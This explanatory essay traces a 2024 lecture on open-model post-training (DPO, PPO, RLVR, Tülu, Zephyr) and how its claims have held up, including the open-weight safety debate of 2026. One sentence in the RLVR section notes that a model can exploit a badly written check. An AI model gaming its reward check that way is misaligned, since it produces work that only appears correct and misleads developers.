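In the last row, the model is only 37% as likely to give the preferred answer as before training, yet the loss has improved exactly as much as in the row above because the rejected answer's probability has fallen further. Each training step pushes the preferred answer's probability up and the rejected one's down, but the two answers often share much of their wording, so lowering the probability of one can also lower that of the other.

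This matters because probabilities add up to one, so any probability the two answers lose goes to other answers, which nobody has compared and which may be better or worse. In *Lecture 6* of the course based on his book, Lambert shows a DPO run on a small Ai2 model in which the margin widened while the chosen answer's probability gradually fell. He writes in the corresponding book chapter, *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, that the exact impact is not well known.

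*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example of the problem. A model can give three answers, and it starts by giving the first two half the time each and the third never. The only preference pair favours the first answer over the second. A model that gives the first answer 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time minimizes the DPO loss, because it never gives the second. The original RLHF objective rules this out because its penalty for giving an answer that the starting model never gives is infinite.

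The example proves that the DPO loss permits bad solutions, but it doesn't prove that training finds them. Real language models also give every answer at least a tiny probability. Xu and colleagues also trained small networks on an artificial problem with eight prompts and eight answers. DPO raised one answer's probability from 0.11 to 0.23 even though that answer was missing from the preference data, while reinforcement learning with the penalty kept such answers rare.

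### Zephyr

Rafailov and colleagues published their DPO paper on 29 May 2023. They tested the method on sentiment control, summarization and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Lambert remembered that everyone read the paper but nobody knew what to do with it, and that he and his colleagues nearly gave up on the method several times. Hugging Face released Zephyr-beta, the first DPO model to attract wide attention, in October.

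By then developers had a better base model and better data. The French company Mistral had just released Mistral 7B, the strongest base model of its size. A group in China had published UltraFeedback, a collection of 64,000 prompts, each with four answers from various models. GPT-4 rated the answers for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, which got around the shortage of human preference data.

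To build Zephyr, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) first fine-tuned Mistral 7B on UltraChat, a set of conversations written by GPT-3.5. After training on all 1.47 million conversations, the model capitalized words incorrectly and often opened with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car, so they filtered the set down to about 200,000. For DPO, they used the top-rated UltraFeedback answer to each prompt as the chosen response and one of the other three, picked at random, as the rejected one, because always picking the worst would have made the task too easy. Training runs typically took two to four hours on 16 A100s.

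The missing setting was the learning rate. Tunstall and colleagues used a peak of $5\times10^{-7}$ for DPO, forty times smaller than their rate for instruction fine-tuning. Lambert said this was odd in a field with a running joke that $3\times10^{-4}$ is the only learning rate anyone needs.

Zephyr scored 7.34 out of ten on MT-Bench. Meta's Llama 2 Chat, with ten times as many parameters and a large budget for human feedback, scored 6.86, and GPT-3.5 scored 7.94. Tunstall and colleagues also trained versions with parts of the recipe missing:

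| Training on Mistral 7B | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| Instruction fine-tuning only | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| Instruction fine-tuning, then more of it on UltraFeedback's best answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| Instruction fine-tuning, then one pass of DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |

The third row is the most informative because it shows that imitating the best answers in UltraFeedback made the model worse, while learning from the contrast between better and worse answers improved its MT-Bench score. (The AlpacaEval gain is well within the margin of error.) Two more passes of DPO raised the final model's MT-Bench score to 7.34, even though the model already ranked the training pairs almost perfectly after the first. But it scored nearly as high as Llama 2 Chat before any DPO, so a good deal of Zephyr's success came from Mistral's base model and the instruction data.

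GPT-4 also rated the training data and judged both benchmarks. Tunstall and colleagues acknowledged that GPT-4 favours models trained on its own output. They also chose not to address safety. When Ai2 researchers later gave Zephyr prompts designed to draw out hateful text, an automatic classifier marked 64% of its answers as toxic, compared with none of Llama 2 Chat's. Zephyr was a popular alternative for people who found Llama 2 too cautious, but it had received hardly any safety training.

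Lambert worked on the Hugging Face team that made Zephyr and is third of the paper's 14 authors. His book lists Zephyr among the models he has released. As he said in the lecture, it came out after he had left Hugging Face, and by then he had moved to Ai2.

### Tülu 2

In November 2023, Ivison, Wang and colleagues showed in *Camels in a Changing Climate* that DPO could work on a large model, which had been unclear after Zephyr. The paper introduced Tülu 2, a family of models built on Llama 2. They fine-tuned each size on 326,154 examples, including conversations from ShareGPT and OpenAssistant, then applied DPO with UltraFeedback and Zephyr's settings. To their surprise, the settings worked unchanged on the largest model, which had 70 billion parameters. Its DPO training took about a week on 512 cores of Google's AI processors.

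Lambert is the fourth of eleven authors. He said in the lecture that the project was already under way when he arrived at Ai2 and that he "just helped to kind of get it across the line".

| Model | MT-Bench before and after DPO | AlpacaEval before and after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 7B | 6.30 → 6.27 | 73.9% → 85.1% |
| Tülu 2 13B | 6.70 → 7.00 | 78.9% → 89.5% |
| Tülu 2 70B | 7.49 → 7.89 | 86.6% → 95.1% |

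The 70B model scored higher on MT-Bench than any other open-weight model at the time. Lambert recalled that it finished a couple of points below GPT-3.5 in Chatbot Arena. Part of the AlpacaEval gain may come from that test's bias towards length, since DPO made the 70B model's answers 40% longer.

DPO changed scores little on most tests of knowledge, reasoning and code, but the 70B model's score on question answering in languages other than English fell from 53.6 to 35.8. Ivison and colleagues attributed this to mostly English training data. The drop lowered the model's average across all tests, so the claim in Lambert's slides that "DPO scales" held for English chat but not for question answering in other languages.

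### DPO or PPO?

Tülu 2 prompted a public argument about direct preference optimization. Lambert said it was all that language researchers on Twitter talked about for about a month.

The argument for DPO was mainly practical. PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, needs a reward model and usually another model that estimates how well an unfinished answer will turn out. The model being trained also has to write new answers throughout training, which is slow. DPO needs none of this, so a small team can try many datasets in the time one PPO run takes. In the lecture, Lambert granted that this doesn't show which method can ultimately produce better models, but he thought that easy progress sometimes matters more.

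PPO's defenders pointed out that it trains on new answers the model generates as it learns. DPO learns from a fixed set of answers, which in Zephyr's case were written by other models. If the model develops a new bad habit during training, no pair in the data will correct it. With PPO, the habit shows up in the model's own answers, and the reward model can give those answers a low score. PPO can also use prompts for which nobody has collected preferences.

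Lambert cited two model releases in favour of PPO, but neither is strong evidence for it. Starling, a 7-billion-parameter model from Berkeley, scored 8.09 on MT-Bench in November 2023, which he said beat every model except GPT-4. Its developers trained a reward model on a new dataset, Nectar, and then used a method similar to PPO. Since the data was also new, it is unclear from the score whether the data or the method made the difference. Lambert also said that Nvidia had shown PPO to be better than DPO with SteerLM, but his slides from May 2024 describe SteerLM as attribute-conditioned fine-tuning, which, unlike PPO, is not reinforcement learning. Its developers labelled answers with ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and trained the model to write to a requested rating, much as Koala's developers had done with "helpful" and "unhelpful".

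His better evidence came from experiments at Ai2, where he worked. Asked which method he used, he said that PPO was coming out only slightly ahead of DPO in those experiments. He also mentioned a recent systematic study that favoured PPO, almost certainly the one by Xu and colleagues, which had appeared that week.

Xu and colleagues investigated why ChatGPT and Claude relied on PPO while DPO topped the academic leaderboards, and concluded that academics had been running PPO badly. PPO did best with large batches, rewards rescaled within each batch, and a reference model that slowly followed the trained one instead of staying frozen. In both dialogue and coding tests, PPO with these settings beat DPO and every other method they tried. Their most quoted figure, a rise from 16.4% to 22.4% on a set of programming contest problems, compares their 34-billion-parameter PPO model with AlphaCode,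 an older DeepMind system, not with DPO. Code also suits reinforcement learning because a program can test whether an answer works, which avoids the reward model's errors.

The Ai2 experiments came out in June in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which Lambert also co-authored. The paper reports training Tülu 2 13B on each of five preference datasets, once with DPO and once with PPO. Both methods used the same examples, at most 60,908 from each dataset. The figures are averages over six categories of tests, and the model scored 56.8 before any preference training.

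| Preference data | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange votes | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena votes (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | 1.2 |
| Anthropic's human comparisons | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.2 |

PPO outperformed DPO on all five datasets, by 0.7 points on average. It led by 2.9 points in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, and trailed by 2.5 in truthfulness. The two methods were about equal in safety on four of the datasets. The safety lead comes entirely from the fifth, Chatbot Arena, where training made the model much less safe, but less so with PPO. The reasoning lead comes mostly from Nectar. Ivison and colleagues noticed that PPO-trained models were far more likely to write out their working on mathematical problems, which may partly explain this lead.

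The choice of data made a bigger difference. Average scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets, all used with DPO. UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled, produced better results than any of the human-labelled datasets. This suggests that the shortage of human preference data held open developers back less than Lambert feared, at least on these tests. No dataset changed factual knowledge scores by more than about a point.

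A better reward model improved PPO's results unevenly. Replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised accuracy on school mathematics from 53% to 58%, but raised the overall average by only 0.6.

### Life after DPO

Lambert had written about the DPO debate in his newsletter, and he returned to it in "Life after DPO" in May 2024. He summarized the Ai2 work as "PPO gets the best model, but we don't know why". He also credited DPO with making alignment research much easier to get into.

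Lambert was more interested in a compromise that keeps the DPO loss but uses fresh data. In D2PO, a method he had worked on, the model generates new answers during training and a reward model labels them as new pairs. This addresses the strongest objection to DPO but makes the method less simple. Meta said it had used both DPO and PPO on Llama 3, along with instruction fine-tuning and rejection sampling, in which a reward model selects the best of several answers to train on.

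In his book Lambert puts DPO "a hair behind" reinforcement learning and says that the choice of algorithm matters far less than the starting model and the data. The Ai2 results support him on data. DPO training on UltraFeedback gained 4.2 points over the starting model, and PPO added another 1.2. The evidence on the starting model is less direct, because that study used only one, but Zephyr's strong scores before DPO also suggest that it matters. Lambert's comparison applies to learning from preferences. Fresh attempts by the model are much more useful when a program can check the answers, as with mathematics or code, and Lambert expects investment in reinforcement learning for reasoning models to make its lead over DPO permanent.

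DPO has since become one of several training stages. In *Tulu 3* (2024), Ai2 used it after instruction fine-tuning and before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answers. The largest model trained this way had 405 billion parameters. According to Lambert's 2026 course, Hugging Face and Ai2 used DPO on worked reasoning in 2025 for SmolLM 3 and Olmo 3. Liquid AI applied a length-corrected version to its LFM2 models before a final round of RLVR, and Nvidia combined DPO with a related loss for Nemotron 3.

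These developers all publish their recipes, but Lambert notes that DPO seems to come up much less often at frontier labs. He thinks that most large labs have enough engineers to run methods with higher peak performance, and that DPO helps most when a model has learned from a mix of teacher models, as Olmo has. He now describes DPO as a way to get a solid model but not the best one.

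## What the newsletter and the RLHF book added and corrected

Since the lecture, Lambert has kept writing about open models, mainly in his newsletter, Interconnects, and his book on RLHF. Interconnects began as a hobby, but he committed to writing it every week soon after ChatGPT appeared, and it now has more than 300 posts. He bought the domain for the book in May 2024, a month after the lecture, and drafted the first chapters that August. In the post *5 useful things you'll learn in my new post-training textbook (shipping now!)*, he recalls wanting to explain methods, such as rejection sampling, that he couldn't find explained online. He reworked some older newsletter posts into chapters. Manning printed the book in July 2026, and it is also free online with a 12-hour course. Lambert admits that the book's title is a little outdated, since RLHF is now only one part of post-training.

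### The slump of 2024

The book's first chapter covers many of the same models as the lecture, but Lambert now presents the history as a series of surges and lags in open methods. In the spring of 2023, open developers were releasing models faster than the large companies were. Open methods then lagged during a period when many people doubted that RLHF was needed and open groups could not afford the $100,000 to $1 million that companies spent on data. DPO brought another surge that autumn.

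The second slump came in 2024, the year of the lecture. Researchers kept publishing variants of DPO, but a year after Zephyr, UltraFeedback was arguably still the best open preference dataset. Meta's report on Llama 3.1 and Nvidia's on Nemotron 4 340B contained hints that companies were training models in long, multi-stage processes that academic papers barely covered.

Lambert had been more optimistic in April. He expected interesting new models every week for another year or two, and although he joked about the "comedy of papers" extending DPO, he thought the trend was good. He had already noticed one cause of the coming slump, complaining that two or three datasets were behind all the research. But he predicted that Meta would eventually reduce Llama 3's mixture of training methods to a single algorithm, and so far the opposite has happened. His own team's next big project used three methods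 in sequence, and his book describes post-training as a many-stage process.

### Reinforcement learning beyond human feedback

Near the end of the lecture, someone asked about alternatives to next-token training. Lambert replied that reinforcement learning gives developers "extreme flexibility on the loss function", because they can reward anything they can score. He wondered why there should be any limit on using more of it, and suggested that this could be the ten-year goal of RLHF.

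The first big step came seven months after the lecture, in November 2024, when *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) as the stage after DPO.

1. The developers collect prompts whose answers a program can check. For Tülu 3, these were mathematics problems with known solutions and instructions with explicit constraints, such as a required number of paragraphs.
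2. The model writes an answer to each prompt, including any working.
3. The program compares the final answer with the known solution, or tests whether the answer meets the constraint.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO in this case, makes the successful answers more likely. The usual penalty stops the model from drifting too far.

The objective is the same as in RLHF, except that a simple check replaces the reward model's score $r(x,y)$:

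$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\alpha & \text{if the answer passes the check}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\alpha$ is a fixed positive number. Flattery or a confident tone earns nothing, although a model can still exploit a badly written check.

The largest Tülu 3 model scored as follows after each stage.

| Test | Instruction fine-tuning | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
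| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 93.6 | 94.2 | 95.5 |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| Code (HumanEval) | 95.7 | 97.2 | 95.9 |
| Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |
| Average of all ten tests | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 |

RLVR helped most on competition mathematics, where it more than recovered what DPO had lost. The score for code, which was not among the RLVR tasks, fell slightly. The average rose by 1.1 points, about half the gain from DPO. That put the model ahead of Meta's assistant built on the same base model (79.0) and just behind GPT-4o (81.6). The smallest Tülu 3 averaged 65.1, below the 66.5 of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, although the paper's abstract lists Qwen 2.5 7B among the models that Tülu 3 surpasses.

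DeepSeek made the approach famous two months later with R1, its reasoning model. According to Lambert's book, the reinforcement learning for R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining the base model, or about 5% of the combined total. Ai2 had used a similar method first, but Lambert admits in his farewell post for Interconnects that Ai2 was too slow to react to reasoning models. He had hoped to release Olmo 3, Ai2's fully open model, by June or July 2025, but it came out late that year.

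Ai2 ran reinforcement learning on 200 GPUs for four weeks to train Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, released in December 2025. That is about 134,000 GPU-hours, compared with 24 for fine-tuning Alpaca. The total is nearly as high as DeepSeek's for R1, although hours on different processors are not strictly comparable. Lambert adds that a single experiment on how reinforcement learning scales can now take 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours.

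These developments led Lambert to revise one of his theories. In the April 2025 edition of the book, he argued that post-training mostly draws out abilities the base model already has. His example was OLMoE, a small Ai2 model whose average score rose from 35 to 48 with new post-training and almost no change to its pretraining. In the current edition, he says this view will probably hold only for lighter post-training, not for the compute-heavy training of frontier models.

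Lambert was right about the direction, and the change came much sooner than "ten-year goal" suggests. But RLVR succeeded by leaving out human feedback. No program can check tone, tact or the decision to refuse a request, so developers still depend on preference data for these, despite its errors.

### Was human-written data the main shortage?

Lambert said in the lecture that data was the biggest limitation to alignment and that open developers needed more of it, "particularly if humans wrote it". He warned that synthetic data tends to be repetitive. Seven months later, his team built Tülu 3's preference data almost entirely with models. They had a range of models answer 271,000 prompts and used GPT-4o to score the answers. The scoring cost about $10,000, far less than the human data budgets described in his book.

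Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) suggest in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that even less supervision is enough, because neither answer in a preference pair has to be good as long as one is better than the other. (This is Scott Geng, not the Geng who worked on Koala.) They propose that the difference, or delta, shows the model a direction for improvement, and that the model can then go further in that direction than either example.

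They first tested this on the number of bold headings in an answer, which is easy to count. A small Llama model averaged 5.9, and they trained copies of it on answers with only two or three.

| Training | Average headings afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitating answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, preferring 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, preferring 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, with 3 headings in both answers | 6.1 |

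Imitation moved the model down towards the examples, whereas DPO moved it far past them. The result also shows a danger of DPO, since 81 headings is too many and nothing in the pairs set a limit.

The main experiment started from the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 after instruction fine-tuning. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced the elaborate preference data with answers from two small Qwen models. They always labelled the 3-billion-parameter model's answer as better than the 1.5-billion-parameter model's, without checking. The resulting model matched the finished Tülu 3 on a set of 11 benchmarks. Generating the answers took about 6% of the original computation and required no payment for GPT-4o. The preferred answers had to be roughly as good as the model's own. Above that threshold, the difference in quality between the two answers mattered most.

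This fits the Zephyr experiments, where DPO helped but imitating the best answers hurt. It also weakens Lambert's case for human data, at least for abilities that standard benchmarks measure. It is weaker evidence about the diversity and robustness he wanted from human writers. The starting model had also already learned from instruction data written by stronger models.

The shortage has also shifted to practice tasks. On *Interconnects* in October 2026, Lambert wrote that many recent gains come from practice tasks that closely resemble the evaluations, and that some open developers may have to buy such data and wait for it. He has an interest in this market because, since June 2026, he has been a paid adviser to Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data.

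### How far behind are open models?

When asked whether open models would catch up with closed ones, Lambert answered "probably not ever completely". He estimated that open models were about a year behind and said this was fine as long as the ecosystem worked.

Later estimates of the gap are mostly smaller. Using an index that combines many benchmarks, the research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed by an average of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models* gives a longer lag in cybersecurity. So does the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Lambert tracks Chinese and American models separately.

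| Date | Source | What was compared | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General capability | 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General capability | 4 months |
| August 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| December 2026 | Lambert | General capability, Chinese models | 4–6 months |
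| December 2026 | Lambert | General capability, American models | usually 8–9 months |

A lag in months can make the gap look small. In April 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6 on Epoch's index, lower than Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored 158.2. From January to May 2026 the gap averaged 8 points, which Epoch compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, released more than eight months apart.

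The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, estimates a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can prepare for tests they have seen. Lambert agrees that even the best open-weight developers do this "a little". When the testing company Artificial Analysis revised its index in October 2026, adding harder science and agent tasks, eight closed models scored higher than Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model on the index. Lambert thought the old version had made open models look better than they were.

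Lambert did not foresee who would be making the open models. In the lecture, he said that none of the progress would have happened without Meta's Llama. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) uses download counts from Hugging Face to show how quickly that changed. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025 and reached 1.15 billion by March 2026, compared with 723 million for American models. Llama's share of new fine-tuned models fell from a peak of 44% in August 2024 to 11% in February 2026, while Qwen's reached 69%. Automated systems inflate download counts, especially for small models, but usage data from the model marketplace OpenRouter shows the same trend. The report measures adoption, not the gap between open and closed models, and its emphasis on national rivalry reflects its origin in Lambert's campaign for more American open models.

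Most of these leading open-weight models come without their training data or a full recipe. When Ai2 released Tülu 3 in November 2024, none of the top 50 models in Chatbot Arena had published its post-training data. Tülu 3 was meant to narrow that gap, and for a while it did. But when Lambert left Ai2 in June 2026, he wrote that fully open post-training recipes were "about as far behind as they ever have been" and falling further. He mentioned training for long tasks with tools, and on-policy distillation, in which a stronger model grades a weaker one's own attempts token by token.

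Lambert's verdict is an expert's impression, not a measurement, and he now runs Trillium Labs, a non-profit that works on the open science of frontier AI and has reason to stress the problem. But he had led Ai2's work on such recipes, so the verdict does not flatter him. It is also consistent with the rising cost of reinforcement learning. Developers can build on Qwen without knowing how Alibaba made it, but researchers need the recipe to learn why a training method works.

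### The dispute over the safety of open weights

Lambert told the Stanford audience that open weights are "not inherently unsafe" and that the debate had mostly converged on this view. He also thought it was acceptable for people to wait a few months before they could download a new capability.

The debate reopened in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company gave access only to selected partners. People began to ask what would happen when anyone could download an equally capable model. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, Lambert replied that similar fears about GPT-2 and GPT-4 had passed. He guessed that running such a model would take about 100 high-end processors and cost $10,000 a day, which would rule out most attackers. But he conceded that cyber abuse might be a line beyond which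 releasing weights becomes "morally grey".

The argument from cost gets weaker over time. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models after a year or less.

By July the White House was reportedly discussing restrictions. In *6 months to live for open models* (2026), Lambert argued that a ban would fail unless China adopted one too, because attackers could still get the models while law-abiding American companies lost them. He thought only a global agreement could set a ceiling. He also accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, arguing that its complaints about distillation (Chinese companies training on its models' outputs) amounted to asking for a ban on its competitors.

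Anthropic sells closed models, but Lambert had become a paid adviser to Arcee AI the month before, a role he discloses on the newsletter's website. Interconnects' *Arcee AI goes all in on open models* describes the company's plan to build open-weight models in the United States.

Later that month Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Dozens of companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, then signed an open letter asking the US government not to restrict open weights. Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

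Amodei set out the opposing case in a post for Anthropic. A company that keeps its weights can monitor how people use a model, block dangerous requests and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Once it releases the weights, it can't reliably monitor use or block requests, and it can't withdraw the model. Amodei also doubted that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while making and distributing a vaccine takes years. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, an essay critical of Amodei, argues that nearly all the defences he has proposed depend on bad actors not having the weights.

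The two men agree on more than Lambert's July post suggests. Amodei denied ever advocating a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". So "not inherently unsafe" has held up, but "mostly converged" has not, because the argument is now about how to treat models above some level of capability. Amodei wants mandatory safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Lambert fears that once a government can review releases, it will raise the permitted level much more slowly for open models, whose developers have weaker lobbyists.

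Security agencies seem to be preparing for such capabilities to spread. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned organisations that AI was making cyber threats faster and more sophisticated. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) interprets the warning as an admission that nobody can keep these abilities from malicious users any longer. If so, the risk would be real, but a ban would come too late.

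A first test came in the autumn, when Lambert judged that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had reached the level that caused the alarm over Mythos. More than a month after its release, he saw little public evidence that much had changed, and he claimed the world would have been more or less fine if the Mythos weights had leaked in April.

A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures followed. Epoch AI showed that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. Lambert largely stood by his claim in a post titled "Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?". But he said he was nervous about it, was not a cybersecurity expert and was no longer sure "fine" was the right word. He pointed out that an attacker needs much more than a working exploit, and guessed that closed models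 were finding most of the flaws.

A quiet month or two is weak evidence either way, because attackers may take time to adopt a new tool and hide what they do with it. The delay Lambert defended in 2024 may also have helped, since Epoch estimates that defenders had comparable closed models for six or seven months before GLM-5.3 arrived. By mid-November, Lambert was writing that a major hack driven by a popular Chinese open-weight model was "a matter of when, not if".
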